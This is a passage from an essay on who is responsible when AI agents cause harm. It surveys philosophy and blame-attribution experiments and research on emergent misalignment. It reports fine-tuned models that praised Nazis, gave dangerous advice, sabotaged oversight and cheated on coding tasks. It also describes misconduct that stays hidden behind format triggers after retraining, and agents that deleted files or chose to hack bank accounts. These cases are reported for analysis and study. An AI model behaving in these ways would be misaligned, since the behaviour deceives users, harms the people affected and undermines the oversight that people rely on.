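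A better explanation than the meaning of a word is that somebody chose to release the learning machine, and may be making money from it, while nobody chose the sandstorm. That is a good reason to make the company pay for damage and take precautions, but it doesn't establish that the company deserves blame for a failure it could not have expected. Danaher has since moved some way towards Königs, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome such gaps.

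### Blaming the machine anyway

Most of these writers assume that blaming a machine is a mistake. Altehenger and Menges (2024) disagree in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, but they do not claim that machines deserve blame. They ask what purposes blame serves for people and whether it can still serve them well enough when directed at an AI system. If it can, we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

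Blame can't plausibly hurt a machine, so it can't serve as retribution, in which Altehenger and Menges see no value anyway. But it has other uses. If a self-driving car puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety, pedestrians can blame it to protest that their safety matters, to show one another which rules they care about, and to start a conversation about how cars should drive. The car doesn't have to understand any of this. People likewise condemn long-dead slaveholders for the benefit of the living. Blame can also mean withdrawing trust, as when users stop relying on a program whose priorities have turned out to be wrong.

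They also think blame might improve the machine's behaviour. A system could learn from people's complaints, or pass them to a human supervisor who would decide whether to change its priorities. With a supervisor, a complaint works only if the company listens, so it is really addressed to the company.

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may distract people from a guilty designer or company, and that this may sometimes be reason enough to blame only the humans. But they add that in some cases no human will be at fault, and in others the culprit may be out of reach when a victim needs support. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first, and bystanders who want to show the other customers that they object. This example helps their case less than it seems to, because the bystanders could show the same solidarity by condemning whoever put the robot in the restaurant.

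Their argument doesn't excuse the developer, and it gives little support to reform language in a company's own statements. In their examples, the people who protest and show solidarity are victims, users and bystanders. A pedestrian who curses a car has not excused its manufacturer. A manufacturer that blames the car has no need to protest to itself, and it is speaking about its own product to people who may have a claim against it.

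Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, insist that AI systems can't be responsible and that treating them as if they were absolves designers and institutions. But they think investigators waste useful information when they dismiss public anger at an AI system as scapegoating. They propose using that anger as a diagnostic signal of where to look.

They sort complaints into three types, and the customer with the deleted files could make all of them. "I don't know why it did that" expresses ignorance, and suggests that the developer explained too little about how the system works. "I couldn't stop it" expresses diminished control, and points to whoever gave the agent so much authority. "No tool should ever do that" expresses condemnation, and suggests that the design or use of the system has broken a shared rule. In each case, the investigator works back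 from the complaint about the machine to decisions people made.

Killoran and Park propose this but don't test whether the type of complaint reliably matches the cause. Complaints are also easy to distort, because people complain about what they know, and much of that comes from the company. Investigators would therefore need the company's records as well as the public's reactions.

Killoran and Park's main case also shows that a company may prefer to attribute decisions to people rather than to its software. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of dead patients alleged that the American insurer UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, while knowing that 90% of its decisions were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the program was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. Public anger at the algorithm could help by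 prompting someone to ask how much freedom those reviewers had to overrule it.

### What a developer owes without being to blame

Even if reasonable testing would not have revealed a failure and nobody deserves blame, the developer still owes people an explanation. Matthias himself gave two meanings of holding someone responsible: expecting them to explain themselves, and treating them as a proper object of resentment or praise. Resentment may be unfair after such a failure, but people can still expect an explanation. A developer that can't explain why its model produced a particular command can still say what it rewarded in training, which tests it ran and what it allowed the agent to access.

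A customer who has lost files needs them back, or compensation, whether or not anyone was careless. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Taxpayers who never used the agent might reasonably object and prefer Danaher's suggestion of strict liability, under which a company that profits from the agent would pay.

The duty to prevent further harm depends least on past fault. After an unexpected failure, the developer may know something about its model that nobody else does, and other companies may be running the same model with wider permissions. The developer has to find out whether the failure could happen there too, and warn them if so. Champagne, who believes that the responsibility gap is real, argues that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept the consequences before release, because afterwards they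 could justifiably say that they had no part in what the machine did.

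## The case that agent-like language describes something real

A developer that warns other companies about its model has to tell them how the model tends to behave, since details of its own faulty settings don't help a company with different ones. Defenders of agent-like language start from this point and argue that training produces general tendencies, which appear in situations very different from those in which the model acquired them. Anyone who leaves these tendencies out of their account of the model will predict its behaviour badly, and will probably choose a fix that covers only the failure that has already happened.

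### Predicting a machine by its goals

The best-known defence of agent-like language is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work from what it is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this when they play chess against a computer and expect it to leave a knight alone because it "knows" that it would lose a rook by taking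 the knight.

According to the abstract of Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a system has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", if we can reliably predict its behaviour in many situations by attributing them to it. This is a low bar, and Dennett was happy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Freire and colleagues point out that taking this stance doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the system really is. They also warn that people sometimes see intentions because of their own habits of interpretation, whatever the system is like. Such habits should eventually fail Dennett's test, since the predictions they lead to would go wrong.

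The design stance works poorly for systems that learn, because nobody designed their behaviour in detail. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. Anyone who relied on the designers' purpose would expect the program to follow the coin if it were moved. "It runs right" is a better prediction, and sounds less human than "it wants the coin". Taking the stance that Dennett defended can therefore lead to a fairly dull description.

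Describing language models in terms of beliefs has passed at least one test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects imperfectly. In the most capable models, a single such quantity could reconstruct behaviour across 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answers and decisions, with an accuracy score above 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These were narrow decision problems, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also adopts Dennett's test but finds it much harder to apply to models than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and a description of a situation can easily prompt a model to play a part.

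### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The most striking evidence for general tendencies came from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". "Misalignment" is the field's word for behaviour that departs from what people want of a system.

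In one of their controls, which especially helps the defenders' case, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The resulting model showed almost no misconduct on the same test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original team suspected the difference came from what the answers implied about whoever wrote them, since a teacher's request explains the code without any malice. Someone who described only the code would have predicted the same result both times.

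Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it again after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One version of GPT-4o had learned only to give wrong advice about cars. When the researchers asked it for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, however, became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not generally malicious.

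Wang and colleagues think that a model picks up many characters from the text it first learns from, including some nasty ones. Training on bad advice makes a nasty character more likely, along with that character's other habits. OpenAI therefore suggested that developers ask before training what sort of person would excel at the task and how that person might behave elsewhere. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that an assistant that is malicious when writing Python but decent otherwise would be a very odd character, so it is easier for the model to become generally bad. He added that nobody has a full explanation yet.

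His team also produced misconduct from harmless training examples. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to personal questions, such as the name of a favourite composer, all of which fit Adolf Hitler. When a later prompt used the same answer format, the model sometimes gave its name as Hitler, and it expressed political views that appeared nowhere in the examples. A developer who checked the answers one at a time for harmful content would have passed all 90, because seeing the danger required asking who would give all of them.

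The idea of a character also helps predict which training material will change a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories with contrasting types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type would mention bees and the other crows, so the researchers could trace which type's habits the assistant had absorbed. The characters most like the assistant influenced it most. If a system prompt made the assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more.

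### Dials inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the model for something that corresponded to the change. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, and from those the ten with the most control over misconduct. The strongest of the ten, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

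The researchers then changed the feature's activity directly. Raising it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it reduced misconduct in the misaligned models. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. Lowering the feature almost completely suppressed the misconduct that came from insecure code, but it worked less well on a model that had learned to give bad legal information.

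The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the test for misconduct. Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training, whereas a company's real training is longer and more varied.

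Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, do a similar job for traits that a developer names in advance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The researcher averages the model's internal activity when it displays the trait and when it doesn't, then subtracts the second average from the first. Adding this difference while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Evans worked on these vectors too, and Qureshi's account of the interview compares them to a dial that lets researchers influence the model's behaviour but doesn't explain the model's whole conception of something like evil.

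Such a dial is also a new kind of fix. It adjusts the tendency without changing the numbers that training produced, so saying the model "has learned" would be untrue, just as it would be after a change of permissions.

### What a fix leaves behind

Suppose a company had responded to the bank-robbery answer by blocking every reply that mentioned robbing banks. The next two suggestions on the list were a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The company could block those too without changing whatever led the model to offer them. Similarly, after the fix, the coding agent that had deleted a customer's files could delete nothing outside its working folder. But if the model still tended to clear obstacles at the expense of data, it could overwrite a day's work inside the folder. Restrictions are still useful because they work whatever the model's tendencies are, and they prevent the particular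 harm more dependably than training does.

Retraining does change the tendency, and it seems to need few examples. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary, 120 examples brought the misconduct down to zero. The paper itself reports 0.1 per cent of answers still misaligned in one place and complete suppression after 200 examples in another, but either number of examples is far smaller than the original 6,000. Training on correct *health* advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, but that model still produced insecure code, the original fault, more often than the one retrained on secure code.

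Dubiński and colleagues later found that such corrections can look more complete than they are. They gave a misaligned GPT-4o up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it did almost perfectly on the standard questions. Then they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python, which resembled the insecure code in its harmful training. The model gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate on the standard test, while GPT-4o without the harmful training gave none.

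That is a small remainder, and most of it came from two of the eight questions. But Evans points out that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour affects a lot of them. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones from the start hid far more misbehaviour. When a fifth of the training mix was insecure code, GPT-4o behaved well on standard questions and badly on 22.3 per cent of those in the coding format. Even in the control with the teacher's code, which had seemed reassuring, a GPT-4.1 model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions came in a similar classroom format, though GPT-4o hardly did so at all.

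These results support the defenders' case, because testers who think in terms of a tendency and its origins know where to look for what remains of it. But the results also make reform language harder to defend. A company that had run only the standard questions could have announced in good faith that its model had learned its lesson, and a customer who asked for the answer in Python might have found that it had not.

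### Training a good trait

If bad habits spread from a narrow base, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields to bring them out. These conversations replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. A comparison model got the same amount of training without these conversations.

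The model with the added traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of honesty, safety and similar qualities, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, yet that model still cheated less on impossible coding tasks, where its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. One drawback of the traits was that refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent.

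Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the traits held up under pressure. When the models were told to play a bad medical adviser, average scores on health questions fell from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the model with the traits and from 0.395 to 0.144 for the comparison model. In a second test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. The model with the traits then lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while the other model lost 0.36. But the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so any long course of such training might have given the same protection. The results also come from a company testing its own method, in a laboratory rather than over months of use by customers.

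### One character or many parts

The words "persona" and "values" suggest that there is a particular someone whose character has improved, which may be more than the evidence supports. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers an alternative. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. If the text opens by describing a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model in effect plays that part. The paper compares the model to an improvising performer, who has no fixed script and whose role can change as the scene goes on.

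They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and then names the object. If the player has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, so it never had one in mind. In their view, its character is likewise "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the parts it plays.

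On this account, "our model has become honest" confuses the character with the system that plays it, and the company should claim only that its system now plays an honest assistant more reliably. Some of the newer evidence fits. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction about role-playing an unexpected character, which kept the persona from appearing in ordinary use. Several later instructions brought it back in some models, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A person who had truly reformed would not relapse when told to behave. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related across OpenAI's models, with an average correlation of about 0.1, where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the models identically. If each model had one good or bad character that governed everything it did, the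 scores should be much more strongly correlated.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before fine-tuning, and they said it was unclear how well their account would hold afterward. Later researchers have kept the idea that a model plays a role, but they treat the role as more stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the later stages of training as teaching a model to play one particular character, and examines how reliably the model stays in that character. Marks and colleagues propose a similar view in their persona selection model (2026), and according to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), they recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about assistants as productive. Wang and colleagues interpret even the "toxic persona" feature as representing a *simulated* character with consistent traits.

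The two camps are therefore closer than their vocabularies suggest. Both expect training to make some behaviour more likely in new situations, but they disagree about whether to attribute that behaviour to the model or to a role it plays. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that the role-play framing permits anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". The framing does not make the harm any less real. Shanahan and colleagues remark that a user whom an agent had tricked into sending money would find little consolation in knowing that the agent was only playing a role.

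What the role-play account does rule out is the reformed offender. An actor who stops playing villains has not repented of anything.

### From the tendency to the trainer

The evidence so far does not show that a model is a moral agent. Glass tends to shatter, and a thermostat passes Dennett's test for having beliefs, but nobody holds either morally responsible. A company can therefore say that its model tends to destroy data without implying guilt, as "learned its lesson" does. The defenders' argument supports talk of tendencies, and some talk of goals where it predicts behavior well. It does not support the language of guilt and improvement, which is the part of reform language that critics object to most.

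Naming a tendency also raises the question of where it came from. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding a model for the chosen traits improved its results on seven of ten representative tests. A control model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of them, so the difference came from the reward, which people at the company had picked. Anthropic instead uses a written "constitution" that sets out the values it wants its models to have. No direct comparison of the two methods exists yet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, but in both the company decides what to aim for.

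Training doesn't always produce the tendency a developer aimed for, and the 90 harmless answers show how badly a developer could be surprised. But surprise has become a weaker excuse since 2025, because developers now know that narrow training can have broad effects, and they have at least experimental tools for detecting those effects before the usual tests do.

A dog has a temperament without being a moral agent. When the owner of a dog that bites says "he goes for cyclists", she describes the dog as the doer, but she also lets everyone know that she ought to keep him on a lead near roads. If he later bites a cyclist, her own words count against her. Saying "the gate was faulty" would have been less awkward for her, but also less useful to the neighbour who looks after the dog when she is away. A deployer is like that neighbour, because it can take precautions only against what the developer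 has disclosed.

Comparing developers to dog owners understates developers' responsibility in some respects. The owner did not choose the dog's instincts and has only one dog, while a developer selects the training and may supply the same model to thousands of businesses. In another respect the comparison overstates their responsibility, because people have lived with dogs for a very long time and know roughly what to expect of them. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a model behaved well until a question mentioned fishing, after the researchers had mixed poisonous seafood recipes into its training. Nobody has comparable experience with a model like that.

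An employer has more influence over conduct than a dog's owner, and uses some of the same means as a developer. Imagine a bank that pays its staff a bonus for every account they open and never checks whether the customers wanted one. A clerk opens hundreds of unwanted accounts. The bank sends him on an ethics course and announces that he has changed, but keeps paying the bonus. Before long another clerk will do the same. A developer makes the same mistake as the bank if it retrains its agent on a few examples of asking first, but goes on rewarding finished tasks and ignoring lost data whenever it trains a new version.

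The employer comparison has a flaw that makes it attractive to a company with something to hide. The clerk knew better and could have refused, so he deserves part of the blame, and the bank can fairly point to him whatever the law says about employers. A model can't share the blame in this way, so a company that describes its agent as a wayward employee implies that there is another culprit when there isn't one.

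The company in the earlier example could have given customers the information that defenders care about without borrowing the language of reform. It could have written that its training had rewarded finishing tasks but had not penalized data loss, so the model tended to delete whatever was in its way. It could have added that further training had made this rarer but might not have eliminated it. Other businesses running the model would have known to limit what it could delete, and all customers would have known that the company had trained it.

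## Whether wording changes whom people blame

If critics of reform language are right, readers should blame the model more and the company less when a company presents its model as the culprit. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people blame the model more. The evidence that they blame the company less is much weaker, and most of it comes from studies in which people had to divide a fixed amount of blame.

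The experiments also differ in what they changed. Some researchers reworded a text without changing its facts. Others gave the AI system a name and a personality, or more freedom to choose its own methods. If readers blame a system more because it chose to break into a bank, they are responding to what happened rather than to the wording. Only the experiments that reworded a text therefore test the critics' prediction directly.

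### A candle and a tablecloth

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read about a Mrs Smith who reaches for a napkin and starts a fire. In one version, she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Both versions imply that Mrs Smith knocked the candle over, but readers of the first blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team has since replicated the result.

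The experiment shows that a person gets more blame when she is the subject of the verb. The critics' argument also requires that one party gets less blame when another becomes the subject. The experiment doesn't show this, because readers were never likely to blame the candle instead of Mrs Smith. In another experiment, readers held radon gas more responsible when the text made it the agent, but radon has no manufacturer who could benefit from that shift.

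Applied to AI, the candle experiment mainly supports making the company the subject of the sentence, as in "we let the agent delete anything". It does not support repair language. The repair statement in the earlier example, "a fault in our coding product's permission settings led to the loss of a customer's files", has much the same grammar as the sentence saying that the candle toppled. If that wording reduced the blame on Mrs Smith, it could also reduce the blame on a software company.

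### One medical error, two accounts

Petersen and Almor tested whether people hold a company less responsible when its AI system is the grammatical subject. Their 122 participants, students at the University of South Carolina, read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that had recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people were hospitalized and one died. In the agentive version, the chatbot "tried to provide" accurate advice and "made an error". In the other version, the company had designed the chatbot to provide accurate advice, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated the responsibility of the chatbot, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100.

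The average responsibility ratings barely differed between the two versions. The company scored 72.1 in the agentive version and 69.3 in the other, the reverse of what critics would expect. The chatbot scored 49.9 and 49.1 respectively. With so few readers, the true effect on the company's rating could easily lie in either direction. A rough 95 per cent range, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 5 points less responsibility under agentive wording to about 11 points more.

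Petersen and Almor based their conclusions on a statistical model rather than on these averages. Because the ratings bunched at values such as 0, 50 and 100, the model treated them as ordered steps. It also let the effect of wording vary with how much experience of AI each student reported. In this model, agentive wording increased the responsibility that less experienced students assigned to the chatbot and reduced the responsibility that students overall assigned to the company. They conclude that such wording can lead even experienced people to excuse AI companies from responsibility.

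The result for the company is hard to rely on. Petersen and Almor report that the effect of wording grew stronger with experience, but in their model the effect and its interaction with experience have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and z = 2.42), which would ordinarily mean that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience increases. Few of the students had much experience, as half rated theirs at 10 or less out of 100.

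The two versions also differed in more than the grammar used to describe the chatbot. The non-agentive version opened with the company and mentioned "the company's data", so it referred to the company more often, while only the agentive version called the recommendation an error. Even a clear difference in ratings of the company could therefore have come from naming it more often rather than from humanising the chatbot. Both versions also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, so every reader learned that some people held it responsible, which a company's own statement would rarely mention.

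### Eight pages of humanlike prose

A much larger experiment found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had American adults read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions. People reading about language models were told either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

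Before and after reading the articles, participants were shown short scenarios in which AI had contributed to harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. For each scenario, they ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. Of the 815 people in the analysis, 718 read one of these four sets of articles. In every group, the developer's average rank was between 1.96 and 2.09 both before and after reading.

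Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something has *no* effect. When they pooled the two technologies, the results for developers were 6.4 times as likely if humanlike wording made no difference as if it made one, typically of about a quarter of a rank. The figure for the AI system was 7.3. They treat anything above 3 as moderate evidence.

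This is the best evidence against the critics' prediction, although it doesn't rule out a small effect. When Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect would typically be half as large, the evidence on developers fell below 3 for each technology taken separately. They also point out that people encounter humanlike descriptions of AI repeatedly, and that a single session can't show what effect years of exposure might have.

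The design also limits what can be inferred from the experiment about company statements. The harm scenarios were worded identically for everyone, so the experiment tested whether humanlike prose on one subject affects how people judge a different event a few minutes later. The researchers chose explainer articles for their neutral stance, and none was written to account for an accident. The students in Petersen and Almor's study, by contrast, judged the incident that the wording described.

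The researchers had a further group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic AI risks to check that one reading session could change anyone's views. The warnings made people far more negative about AI's effect on society but didn't noticeably change how they ranked developers. Perhaps warnings about catastrophe give people no reason to reconsider who is to blame in a case about a restaurant's opening hours. Still, the check didn't show that reading could change the ranking, which is the measure that matters here, and a three-place ranking may be too coarse to register small changes of mind.

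### An AI with a name and a dog

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its resident physicians, who numbered more than 1,300, off its first list for COVID-19 vaccines, though it included some people who worked remotely. Its leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms", and protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024) uses this episode in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* to introduce three studies of perceived mind, which is how far people think a system can plan, make decisions and have feelings.

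In the first study, which had no experimental manipulation, 180 people read about AI failures based on real cases, including one in which photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale, then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. The shares for the programmer and the government did not change significantly.

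These are correlations, so they can't show that seeing a mind in the AI made people blame the company less. Someone who already blamed the AI might have attributed more of a mind to it to justify that view.

Joo then manipulated perceived mind directly. In the second study, 163 participants read about an AI called Tay that had decided the order of vaccinations at a university. Some also read that Tay was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. This time, participants rated each party's fault on a separate seven-point scale. Those who read the biography blamed the AI more, but they didn't blame the company, the programmer or the government significantly more or less. If anything, they tended to blame these three slightly more.

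In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were also told that the AI was called Tony, liked to play the guitar, and had "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100 per cent of the blame, and those who read this description assigned more to the AI and less to the company than the others did.

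The fall was only just significant (p = 0.045), and only in a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in one direction. A two-tailed test would have given p ≈ 0.09. The one-tailed test is harder to defend because Joo did not predict at the outset which of the humans would benefit, although the first study had by then given some reason to expect it would be the company.

Even if the effect is real, it is weaker evidence about wording than it might seem. Saying that an AI system can make intentional decisions is a claim about its abilities, and people who believe it have some reason to revise their judgment. Details such as a dog and a favourite film are closer to product design than to a press release. The robot research that Danaher cited, in which people put more blame on robots that looked more human, also concerned a design feature, the robot's appearance. A company could exploit a humanlike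 design, but it would have to do so before the accident, when choosing the product's name and voice.

The biographies raised perceived mind only slightly, from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7 in the second study and from 2.1 to 3.0 in the third. Participants blamed the company more than the AI throughout. Joo sees the results as an early sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but warns against reading too much into them because they depended on how the studies measured blame.

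### A bank robbery with and without a developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses highly agentive language. In its basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system "took the initiative" and decided on its own to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated everyone involved on separate scales from 0 to 100.

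When the story included only Brown and the AI system, the AI got most of the blame. In one experiment, the AI scored 74 and Brown 50. When Brown had told it to break into the accounts, the AI scored 47 and Brown 87. So people blame a machine more, and the person instructing it less, when the machine has chosen the means itself.

Another experiment added the developer to the scenario. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had run the tests, learned that the system could plan attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors.

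| Average blame, 0–100 | Brown ordered the hacking; developer ignored its tests | AI chose the hacking; developer skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

The AI got 19 points more blame when it had chosen the crime. Blame for the developer also rose slightly, but the difference was not significant. If blaming a machine simply reduced blame for its maker, the developer should have received less blame in the story where the AI "figured out on its own" how to get the money.

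This comparison is complicated because the versions differed in the developer's fault as well as the AI's freedom. People may have thought skipping the tests was worse than ignoring their results, which could have hidden some shift of blame away from the developer. But they thought the developer that skipped the tests could have foreseen less, rating it 62 on foreseeability, against 81 for the one that ignored the results. The two still got about the same blame, so a developer evidently can't count on being blamed less because it avoided learning about a danger.

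In the version with the skipped tests, the developer had an excuse, because Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked and the developer maintained that users should supervise it closely. Readers still gave the developer 82 points of blame and Brown 36.

The user, Brown, fared worse when the story left out the developer. When the AI had chosen the crime, Brown scored 50 in the story without a developer and 36 in the story with one, while the AI's score did not change significantly. Different people read the two stories, and Brown wanted the money for a political campaign only in the story without a developer, so adding the developer may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that when a statement about a rogue agent omits the company's mistakes, some of the blame may fall on the customer who gave the agent its task, a danger that critics of reform language rarely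 mention.

A company that cared only about finding a convincing culprit might do better to blame an employee than an AI system. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in one version, so that an AI told Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown scored 94 for blame, while an AI that made the same decision scored 74.

These experiments can't settle whether wording matters, because no group read the same events in less agentive language. They do show that agentive language doesn't prevent people from blaming a developer when the story also describes what the developer did wrong. That supports the defenders' reply that a statement can name both the model and the company. But the hypothetical reform statement about the deleted files mentioned no tests and no decision to release the agent, so its readers would have much less reason to blame the company than Carro and Lagnado's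 participants did.

### Shares of blame and amounts of blame

The results fit together better once the method of measurement is taken into account.

| Experiment | What differed | How people gave blame | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor | Wording of the incident | Separate scales | Averages almost equal; higher in the model for less experienced readers | Slightly higher on average; lower in the model |
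| Hou and colleagues | Wording of earlier reading | Ranking, no ties | No effect | No effect |
| Joo, study 1 | Participants' own view of the AI's mind | Shares of 100% | Higher | Lower |
| Study 2 | A name and biography | Separate scales | Higher | No significant change |
| Study 3 | A name, character and stated abilities | Shares of 100% | Higher | Lower, in a one-tailed test |
| Carro and Lagnado, with developer | The AI's freedom and the developer's fault | Separate scales | Higher | No significant change |

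Clear falls in company blame appear only where people had to divide blame into shares totalling 100 per cent. This rule can lower the company's share even if nobody blames the company less. Suppose a reader rating each separately would give the company 80 points out of 100 and the AI 20. As shares, these are 80 and 20 per cent. She then reads a more vivid account of the AI's behaviour and raises its rating to 60, but keeps the company's at 80. The total is now 140, so the company's share drops to 57 per cent. A researcher who had recorded only shares would report that blame for the company had fallen by 23 percentage points, although the reader's rating of it had not changed.

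A ranking without ties would not have shown the change, because the company comes first both times. If the AI's blame had risen to 90, the company would have dropped to second place, again without any change in what the reader thought of the company. Rankings can therefore hide a large change in blame or exaggerate a small one, depending on how close the parties were to begin with.

Separate scales avoid this, but they let people blame one party more without blaming another less. They also have a maximum, which 18 of the 122 students in Petersen and Almor's experiment gave the company, so no change in wording could have raised those ratings. There is some evidence that such scales can still detect blame moving from one party to another, since Brown's score appears to have fallen when the developer entered the story, even though the scoring didn't require it.

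Shares make sense for things that people have to divide, such as a bill for damages or the space in a news report, because anything that goes to the AI comes from somebody else. But a model can't pay, so if compensation followed the percentages people gave in Joo's studies, the victim would not receive the share assigned to the AI. A fixed total may therefore be a reasonable way to study who ends up paying, but it is a poor way to find out whether people have stopped blaming the company.

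Blame on people can also change while blame on the machine stays the same, as in the hospital experiment from *In the loop, out of sync*. Some readers may stop looking once they have one culprit, as the critics describe, but this isn't a general rule about how people assign blame.

### An experiment on statements about a fix

Participants in all of these experiments judged failures without being told that the system had since been corrected. The results therefore can't show whether saying "it has learned from this mistake" affects whom people blame, or whether readers give the company credit for the fix, as the critics claim.

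An experiment on this could use the coding agent that deleted a customer's files to free up space. Every participant would read the same brief report of the deletion, followed by a statement from the company. All the statements would include the sentence "We trained the model further and limited what it can delete." Only the next sentence would vary:

- **Reform:** "Our agent has learned its lesson and now respects customers' files."
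- **Repair:** "The defect is now corrected, and the product protects customers' files."
- **Tendency:** "The model tended to delete whatever was in its way, and now does so less often."

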